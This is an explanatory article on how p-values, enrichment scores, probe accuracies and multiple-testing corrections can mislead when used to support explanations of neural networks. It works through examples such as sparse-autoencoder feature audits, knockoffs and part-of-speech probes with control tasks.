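# Statistical significance and the correctness of explanations of neural networks

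## What p-values, enrichment scores and probe accuracies measure

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. People write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network, and nobody can tell how the network works just by reading them. Researchers therefore propose explanations, such as that one part of a network detects French text or that another keeps track of which bracket is still open. They often support an explanation with a p-value, an enrichment score or the accuracy of a probe. These quantities are well defined, but any of them can look excellent when the explanation is wrong.

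### What researchers measure inside a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 entries. An explanation of the model's inner workings is a claim about what information these lists hold and what later layers do with it.

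A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose the property is whether a token comes from a scientific paper. The researcher runs the model over thousands of tokens, half of them from papers, and saves the activations. They then fit the probe on part of this data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

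A single entry in the list seldom corresponds to a single concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to distinct concepts and affects the model's behaviour on each. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature is one of these directions, together with the inputs that activate it. There are usually far too many features to read by hand, so another language model looks at the tokens on which a feature is active and writes a short description. For example, the website Neuronpedia, which catalogues such features, lists feature 28,098 for Pythia-70M, which GPT-4o-mini described as "statistical coefficients and measurements in scientific contexts".

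An enrichment score is one way to check a description of what a feature responds to. If papers supply 10% of all tokens but 30% of the tokens on which feature 28,098 is most active (the figures are invented), the enrichment for papers is threefold. A formula common in genetics converts the underlying token counts into a p-value.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. One example in the survey is a pair of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another, that together let the model learn from the text in its prompt. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, paste in one component's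 activations from the clean prompt, and record how much of the original performance returns. They usually treat a large recovery as evidence that the component contributes to the behaviour.

### What a p-value is, and what it is not

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no effect. For the probe, the null hypothesis is that activations and labels are unrelated, so its answers are no better than coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. The effect size measures how large the difference or association is, on a scale that does not grow with the number of examples. For the probe, it can be the number of percentage points by which accuracy exceeds chance. Statistical power is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size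 exists. It depends on the effect size, the number of examples and the threshold for rejection, which is by convention p < 0.05.

People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement about them in 2016, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. According to Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. It does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data, and it does not measure the size or importance of an effect. A conclusion should not rest only on whether the p-value passes a threshold. The statement also asks for full reporting, because readers cannot interpret the p-values when a researcher runs many analyses and shows only the significant ones.

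Suppose that one in twenty of the associations a laboratory tests is real, and that its tests have 80% power. Out of 1,000 tests, 40 of the 50 real associations would reach p < 0.05, but so would about 48 of the 950 that are not real, so more than half of the significant results would be false positives.

According to the ASA, a p-value is "not a statement about the explanation itself". The explanation here is the null hypothesis, and a p-value bears even less directly on the researcher's own explanation. A tiny p-value for an association between feature 28,098 and scientific papers would count against the claim that the two are unrelated. It would fit just as well with the feature detecting decimal points, brackets or long words, which are all common in papers.

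Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, see the same gap in explanation methods generally. These methods summarise a complicated function in a few numbers, as a mean summarises a dataset. They argue that such numbers can be interpreted only if they formalise an intuitive question and the link between the two is clear. Feature attribution methods, their cautionary example, score how important each input was to a prediction. These methods give very different answers to what is supposedly the same question, so they cannot all be formalising it.

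### One small effect at three sample sizes

Take a probe whose true accuracy is 51% where chance is 50%. If the null hypothesis held, accuracy measured on n examples would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The usual test statistic, z, counts how many of these standard deviations separate the result from chance:

z = (0.51 − 0.50) / (0.5/√n) = 0.02 × √n

| Test examples | z | Two-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval for accuracy | Power at p < 0.05 |
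|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 47.9% to 54.1% | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.046 | 50.0% to 52.0% | about 52% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.00000000025 | 50.7% to 51.3% | over 99.9% |

The z, p-value and interval columns assume that the measured accuracy is exactly 51%. The network and the probe are the same in every row. In the last row the p-value is about one in four billion, but the probe is still wrong 49 times in 100. A much better probe, with 60% accuracy, reaches z = 2.0 on only 100 examples, so the p-value alone doesn't show whether an effect is ten points or one. The confidence interval shows the size of the effect, which is a good reason to report it.

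The null hypothesis in this example is that accuracy is exactly 50%. Suppose that, because of a mistake in assembling the data, 51% of the test tokens come from papers. A probe that doesn't use the activations and always predicts "paper" then scores 51%, and on 100,000 tokens it gets the same z of 6.3. Its accuracy really does differ from 50%, but the right baseline was 51%. A one-point error in the baseline would hardly matter with 1,000 tokens, but with 100,000 it can account for the entire finding.

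The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but tokens seldom are. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, and their activations are similar. If 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents of equal length, and the probe's successes correlate at 0.05 between tokens of the same document, the tokens carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and z drops from 2.0 to 0.8. Averaging within each document before testing avoids this problem. For probes, keeping each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set also prevents the probe from scoring well by recognising documents it has already seen.

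Other fields encountered large samples earlier. In information systems research, for example, the Internet made samples of well over 10,000 observations common. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) warn that p-values quickly approach zero in very large samples, so a researcher who relies on them alone can claim support for results of no practical significance. They surveyed the field and found a substantial number of papers that supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. Interpretability researchers are even more exposed to this problem, because they can collect new activations from a model for as long as they can pay for computing time.

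### When everything correlates with everything

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought the problem went beyond effects too small to matter. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he describes a questionnaire about family, school, hobbies, religion and plans that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors answered in 1966. He and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables in every possible pair, and all 105 tables showed a statistically significant association. When they split the hobbies and school clubs into separate yes-or-no items, 92% of the resulting 990 tables were significant.

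Meehl writes that these correlations "are facts about the world", not false positives, and have causes of some kind in genes, upbringing and social class. He called this background of real but uninformative correlation the crud factor, and he did not think it was small. In one thought experiment, a psychologist draws a theory from one pot and two variables from another, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. Meehl supposes that variables in the field correlate at 0.30 on average. If the psychologist splits people at the median of the first variable, the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on it, and so by 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on the second. With 37 people in each group, which Meehl found typical of the journals, a one-sided test detects that difference about 64% of the time. The predicted direction is right half the time.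 A theory with no truth in it therefore gets a statistically significant confirmation in about one trial in three, where most readers would expect one in twenty. With unlimited data, the rate would rise to one in two.

Nobody has measured the crud factor for language models in general, and 0.30 is a guess about personality psychology, but the same mechanism should apply to language models. Text from scientific papers differs from other text in its vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and share of digits. Activations reflect all of these differences, so a probe or an enrichment test for "scientific paper" can succeed by detecting any of them. Meehl exempts pure experiments, in which the researcher manipulates the causes. Interventions on a network, such as activation patching, are experiments in that sense, so the worst of his objection doesn't apply to them. But altering almost any component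 of a network will change the output at least a little, and with enough prompts, even a small change will be statistically significant.

### Four claims that lean on one number

A sentence like "this feature represents scientific text (p < 0.001)" can imply at least four claims: that the association exists, that it is large, that the network learned it, and that the network uses it. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

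A significance test assesses whether a network's activity is associated with a concept. A low p-value is good evidence that it is, provided the baseline is right, the examples are independent and the researchers count every analysis they ran. At this level, a correct explanation means only that the activity and the concept go together more than they would by chance.

Whether it is large is a question for the effect size, and even that needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets each probe score between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do from the full input. The quantity of interest is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

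share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes of language models. The ceiling for these probes is mostly unknown, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible score, which makes the shares conservative. An earlier study had reported that Meta's Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Counts of short letter sequences in the names, without any language model, account for 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world. The published probes account for 63–77% of the rest, which still supports the study's claim. For places within New York City, the letter counts account for 33% of the variance, and the published probes account for 22% with the smaller model and 36% with the larger. The names there include boroughs and street numbers, and may explain all of the probes' accuracy.

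Results were similarly mixed for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. Their accuracy shows little on statements about which of two numbers is larger, because the wording alone gives 97–99% accuracy. But when the probes were trained on statements about numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, they still scored 97%, while the wording alone did no better than guessing (49%). This is strong evidence of information beyond the wording, which a p-value computed on the number statements alone could not have provided.

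The third claim, that the network learned the association, requires that the number depend on training. Activations are computed from the input, so even a network with random weights preserves much of the input's information. The natural check is a random baseline, which repeats the analysis on a network or dictionary whose learned values the researcher has replaced with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a formal test, with the null hypothesis that the explanation arises from random computation. A result can be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis that feature and label are unrelated, yet provide no evidence against this much more demanding null.

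Even if a network has learned an association, it may never use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many different probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activations, and that accuracy does not show which of these directions, if any, the model relies on. Researchers usually test this by intervening, either through patching or through ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for something that is causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. This is stricter than the everyday sense of a direction in an SAE's dictionary. Someone who assumes that a feature in the everyday sense is also one in the strict sense has made the fourth claim without testing it.

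Results from interventions can also conflict. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. Statisticians reviewing the area in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) find no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. So at this level it is partly unsettled what "correct" should mean, aside from the question of how to test for it.

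### The case for testing anyway

Significance tests are still worth running. A probe that gets 30 out of 50 examples right has 60% accuracy, but a fair coin lands heads 30 or more times in 50 flips about one time in ten. Chance patterns like this are common in small samples, and people are good at finding them. Without a test, readers can still read too much into a result, and they lose the check that would have caught the noise.

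An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the insides of neural networks, argues that mature fields have converged on the right summary statistics and know their pitfalls, while a young field can be misled by numbers that hide the complexity it wants to study. This is a fair warning about summary statistics, but a weaker argument against error bars, which only show how much a result might change with another sample and aren't meant to capture an explanation.

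Studies of circuits often omit measures of statistical uncertainty. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) observes that researchers usually report intervention results as single estimates, even when they have watched the results come in or steered the evaluation towards suspected failures. These practices can invalidate an ordinary significance test. For example, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one raises a 5% false-positive rate to about 14%. Asiaee proposes a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the researcher chooses to stop. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which examines how much circuit-discovery results vary, warns that unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

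Small p-values are also useful, within limits. In studies with 80% power, nearly three quarters of the significant results should fall below 0.01, so a paper whose results cluster around 0.03 probably had too little data or made too many attempts. When new examples are easy to get, it is sensible to collect more after finding p = 0.03. An extremely small p-value from a modest dataset is also suspicious, because a common cause is that the examples aren't independent.

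Meehl recommended tests that a theory could more easily fail. A theory that predicts only "some association" gets easier to confirm as the data grow, because some association nearly always exists. In physics and chemistry, he points out, theories often predict a particular value, and a significant deviation counts against them, so more data make the test harder to pass. Researchers could test an explanation of feature 28,098 this way by stating beforehand how much ablating the feature will worsen the model's next-word predictions in scientific papers and how little it will change them elsewhere.

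## The dead salmon scan and corrections for many tests

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and a researcher who tests them all will get some small p-values by chance. Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier because a brain scan also produces tens of thousands of measurements.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. To find which parts of a brain are involved in a task, researchers usually test each voxel separately, comparing its signal during the task with its signal at rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, did this with a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels scanned, 16 had a significantly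 different signal during the task at a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Uncorrected results were common at the time. For the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked the fMRI papers that five journals published in 2008 and found that 60% to 75% used a correction, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 presenters did. Many researchers who did not correct used a stricter threshold instead, such as p < 0.001, and ignored very small clusters. Bennett and colleagues object that researchers used the same cut-offs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, so readers could not tell how many false positives to expect.

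The original salmon study is about correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the salmon as an analogy for a different problem, which is that explanations can look just as good on random networks as on trained ones.

### From one test to thousands

When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 threshold avoids a false positive 95% of the time. The probability that twenty independent tests all avoid one is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. For 8,064 such tests at a threshold of 0.001, the expected number of false positives is about 8, and the chance of none is 0.03%.

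The salmon scan had 16 false positives, twice the expected number. One likely reason is that the researchers smoothed the images, which is standard practice, so neighbouring voxels shared their noise and false positives came in clumps. They also didn't adjust for the correlation between successive scans, which can make every p-value too small. Corrections for many tests assume the individual p-values are correct, so they can't fix this error.

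The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, which is at most m × 0.05/m = 5%. This holds however strongly the tests depend on each other.

Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. To see why the thresholds can rise, suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true null hypothesis, at least m₀ hypotheses have not yet been rejected, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the p-values of the m₀ true hypotheses to be no greater than 0.05/m₀, and the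 chance of that is at most 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers who screen many candidates can often tolerate a few errors. Their procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected null hypotheses. If all m null hypotheses were true, a p-value cut-off of t would produce about m × t false positives. If i results pass the cut-off, the estimated share of false positives is m × t/i. To keep this share at or below a target q, the procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i/m, then rejects the null hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

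Their worked example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The difference in hospital deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth smallest of the 15.

| Procedure | What it limits | Threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value | Outcomes declared significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error rate of each single test | 0.05 | 9 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | 0.05/15 = 0.0033 | 3 |
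| Holm | Chance of any false positive | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133 | 4 |

So whether the trial showed fewer deaths depends on which kind of error the reader wants to limit. If no effect is real, as with the salmon, the two error rates are equal, because even a single rejection means that 100% of rejections are false.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee on the false discovery rate for independent tests. Later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence, but features in a dictionary may be related in other ways. The rate is also an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study, so a particular list at 10% may contain 3% or 25% false positives. And the guarantee applies to the whole list, so a researcher who picks the five most intriguing features for a paper has no guarantee about those five.

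### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 features of pure noise and 100 examples, half of them labeled as coming from scientific papers. The features' correlations with the label scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The most extreme of the 1,000 correlations is typically 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so the best feature correlates with the label at about 0.33. On 100 new examples, its correlation will be about zero, give or take 0.1.

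The correlation of 0.33 would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction, because its p-value is about 0.0007, well above the corrected threshold of 0.00005. Suppose, however, that one feature has a true correlation of 0.2 with the label. To pass the corrected threshold, its measured correlation must be at least 0.39. If it passes, the association is real, but the reported correlation is about twice the true one.

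In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues looked for this error in published research. They had noticed correlations above 0.8 between personality scores and brain activity, which seemed too high because both measures are noisy. If a personality scale correlates with itself at about 0.8 on retesting and an fMRI signal at about 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should yield an observed correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), a little under 0.75. They asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had computed their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these papers, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, and had then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these 28 papers.

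Vul and colleagues applied the method to simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of random noise. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with a random "personality" score at p < 0.01, and the average activity of these voxels correlated very highly with the score. They also searched 3,315 stocks and found a set that correlated at −0.87 with temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days.

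A reply, *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), accepts that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributes this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With ten subjects, a correlation must reach about 0.87 to pass p < 0.001, so nothing smaller can appear among the significant results. The two explanations seem compatible, since selection creates the inflation and the sample size determines how large it is. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the best of 1,000 noise features would correlate with the label at only about 0.03. Stricter corrections increase the inflation in small samples because a measured effect must be larger to pass.

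As a remedy, Vul and colleagues recommend selecting on one half of the data and measuring on the other. This is much easier with a language model than with people in a scanner, because running new prompts takes little time or money.

### An audit of 24,576 features

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested a whole dictionary of features at once to find which ones behave differently when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, gets a task wrong. The task was indirect object identification. For example, after "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The model succeeded on 239 of 300 such prompts and failed on the other 61.

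They averaged the activation of each of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 over the last three tokens, then compared the averages between failures and successes. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal spread. Because they planned to interpret the significant features one by one, they also applied Holm's correction. Chance alone could have produced about 1,200 significant features without a correction. After Holm's correction, 146 features were significant.

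The strongest, feature 17,491, had a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a Cohen's d of 2.93. (Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups; 0.8 is conventionally large.) Neuronpedia describes the feature as responding to cryptographic keys. The object changing hands was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of those and on 19 of the other 255. The feature barely activated on those 255. An appealing explanation was that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which then disrupts the model's handling of names.

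Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation by ablating the feature on the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They point out that the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, so the result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

They also used the AUC to compare how well different inputs predict failure. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random failed prompt higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

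| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| 100 features with the largest d | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The model's 768 raw activations, without an SAE | 0.929 |

The raw activations do as well as the features. The comparison may even favour the 100 features, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked them on all 300 prompts, including those they then used to test the classifier. An even simpler baseline, which needs no network, predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys". It catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes, for an AUC of 0.838. Feature 17,491 adds practically nothing to this rule.

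On new prompts generated with other random seeds, the model still failed on 75–93% of those with "the keys". Feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. The features that replaced it had been close behind in the original ranking, but someone who had started from another seed would have based their explanation on a different feature. Without the "keys" prompts, only 5 features passed the correction, partly because only 19 failures remained, which lowered the test's power.

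Holm's correction worked here, so the association with failure is not an accident of having run 24,576 tests. The explanation claims more than that association, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-values suggest, because all 45 "keys" prompts use the same word. They can't show whether other words with a second, technical meaning cause the same failure.

The p-values may also be inaccurate. The first threshold in Holm's procedure was 0.05/24,576, about two in a million. Welch's test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. With only 61 failures and a feature that is zero on most prompts, that approximation can be poor so far out in the tail. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the statistic avoids the assumption, but it takes about 500,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that small.

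### Knockoffs as a control group

Another drawback of testing features one at a time is that if several respond to the same word, all of them pass. Model-X knockoffs test whether a feature adds any information that the others don't. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the method and tried it on genetic data about Crohn's disease. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to an SAE for Pythia-70M.

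1. Run the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and record the SAE features at layer 3. Of 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Give each feature a synthetic copy, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies should have the same correlations with each other, and with the other features, as the originals have.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients towards zero.
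4. For each feature, compute W, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
5. Find the smallest cut-off t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

The copies act as a control group. If a feature adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many useless features are among the strongly positive ones. Enkhbayar's cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

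This guarantee depends on step 2. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) explain that it requires the exact distribution of the features. With an estimated distribution, the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the errors in predicting each feature from the rest. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, the multivariate bell curve, with the features' estimated means and covariances. But SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero; one of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy of such a feature is negative about as often as it is positive and is almost never exactly zero. Barber and colleagues cite cases where matching only means and covariances failed to control the false discovery rate because the true distribution had heavy tails.

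Enkhbayar also estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 sentences. *ARK* (2023), a paper on approximate knockoffs, describes a result that, in a related test, learning the feature distribution from the test sample could inflate false positives without limit if the statistic was unfavourable. The true rate here may well be close to 10%, since eight sentences per feature may be enough for decent covariance estimates and the bounds of Barber and colleagues describe the worst case. But Enkhbayar reports only one run, which isn't enough to tell. One could check by generating artificial labels from a few known features and counting how many others the procedure selects.

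There is some evidence of real signal. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, when about 256 would be expected if none of them mattered, though this comparison also assumes that the copies are good controls. The paper's other evidence is weaker. Enkhbayar reports that the selected features have 5.4 times the average W of the rest (ignoring signs), but selected them for their high W, which is the circularity that Vul and colleagues described. Selecting the top quarter of pure bell-curve noise would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit it.

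Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support the claim about the 75%. The null hypothesis for a knockoff test is that a feature adds no information about sentiment once the other features are known. A feature that tracks sentiment well but duplicates another satisfies this null hypothesis, and a useful feature can also miss the cut-off because the test lacks power. The paper also says that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions of the procedure, not to a single set of discoveries.

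### What a correction leaves untouched

Correcting for 24,576 tests sounds severe, but more data easily makes up for it. Suppose a feature's mean activation differs between two classes by a Cohen's d of 0.05. If one draws a random example from each class, the one from the higher class has the higher activation about 51.4% of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions). With n examples per class,

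z = d × √(n/2) = 0.05 × √(20,000/2) = 5

for n = 20,000. The two-sided p-value is about 0.0000006, which passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000002. That threshold corresponds to a z of 4.75, compared with 1.96 for a single test, so the whole correction costs a factor of (4.75/1.96)², or about six, in sample size.

Corrections for many tests face a further problem if, as Meehl argued, everything correlates with everything. Every feature then has some slight association with the label, so every null hypothesis of no association is false, and the false discovery rate is zero whichever features the researcher selects. Even a useless list of all 24,576 features would have a false discovery rate of zero. A better null hypothesis is that the effect is smaller than some minimum worth caring about, such as a d of 0.2. More data then makes trivial effects less likely to pass the test.

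Even a corrected p-value can't show which description of a feature is right, as with feature 28,098. "Cryptographic keys" and "the word *keys*" fit the results for feature 17,491 equally well, and choosing between them requires examples that fit only one, such as encryption texts that never use the word. Corrections also account only for the tests that a researcher counts, not for the layers, prompts and metrics they tried and dropped.

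A significant feature may also be a poor target for intervention. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a statistical importance score and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select features in four language models, then ablated them. In one example, which they picked afterwards as an illustration, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

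Guo and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary prompts, which show only how the output varies along the directions in which activations naturally vary. An intervention can push activations in other directions, and two models that agree on every observed prompt could respond in opposite ways. No statistic computed from the activations and outputs alone can distinguish such models, even after correcting for many tests. Gradients can help because they measure how the output would respond to a small change in any direction. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. Part of this gap arises because the probes read only the last token and the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

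Interventions also need a correction for many tests. A researcher who patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and reports the best result has selected it from 144. Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components. With 144 heads and a fixed number of trials, this makes a simple confidence interval about 1.5 times as wide. To let researchers stop at any time, Asiaee uses a betting argument. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, trial by trial, that the true average differs from some candidate value. If the candidate is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval consists of all candidates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

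These intervals can be narrow. On the indirect object task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and after 2,000 trials the margin of error on the share of performance recovered was about half a percentage point. But the result applies only to the kind of intervention tested. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one compressed version agreed with the original 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also says the method cannot guarantee that a metric captures the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, it took 110 trials to show that the 3-head circuit recovered at least 90% of performance and 102 trials to show the same for the 13-head circuit, so both passed the test even though they are quite different accounts of the same behaviour.

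## Part-of-speech probes and the dispute over control tasks

A probe's accuracy can be misleading even when a researcher trains only one probe and tests it on new data, because the probe has its own weights and may learn a task that the network never learned. Much of the argument about this problem concerned part-of-speech tagging, which is labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. By 2018, probes could tag words from a network's activations with about 97% accuracy. This could mean that the networks had learned some grammar, or only that the probes had learned to tag words.

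Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave a reason for doubt by showing that probes can predict part-of-speech tags accurately even from an untrained network. They studied encoders, networks that read a sentence and produce a list of activations for each word. They trained some to predict words, some to translate and some to reproduce their input, then trained probes on the activations to predict 45 part-of-speech tags in newspaper text. The best encoder, a language model, gave 97.0% accuracy. An encoder with random starting weights gave 93.8%, more than any encoder trained to reproduce its input.

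Most words nearly always have the same tag, so most of this accuracy is possible without a network. Giving each word its most frequent tag is correct 89.9% of the time. If 89.9% is the floor in Garg's formula and 100% is the ceiling, the language model covers 70% of the gap and the random encoder covers 39%. The random encoder can exceed the floor because it mixes some information about neighbouring words into each word's activations. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough labelled examples, a probe could memorise which combinations of words go with which tags.

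They tested this in two ways. When they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, accuracy was still 94.8% with the language model but fell to 74.5% with the first layer of the random encoder, below the 81.8% from choosing each word's most frequent tag. They also trained probes to identify a nearby word instead of a tag, and the random encoders did better than every trained one. So the trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from making the neighbouring words easier to identify. These results are good evidence that training adds grammatical information, which the 97.0% accuracy alone would not have shown.

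### A random tag for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. To build the control task, a researcher gives each distinct word in the collection of texts one random tag, drawn according to how often the real tags occur. In the sentence "They fish for fish", the real tags are pronoun, verb, preposition, noun. If the draw gives "they" the tag adjective, "fish" the tag pronoun and "for" the tag noun, the control labels are adjective, pronoun, noun, pronoun.

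A control task gives each word an arbitrary tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Fish", for example, might always be tagged as a pronoun, whatever its role. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with these control tags. Because one word's tag gives no information about another's, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag separately, and it can only guess on words missing from the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

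Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model whose two upper layers combine each word with its context. They compared linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. These are the results for the first of ELMo's two upper layers:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
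|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One-layer MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One-layer MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two default probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP is far better at memorising arbitrary ones. Its 0.1-point advantage on real tags could easily come from this capacity. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the control tags right, which is less surprising given that it has about 46,000 weights, one for each pairing of 45 tags with 1,024 activations.

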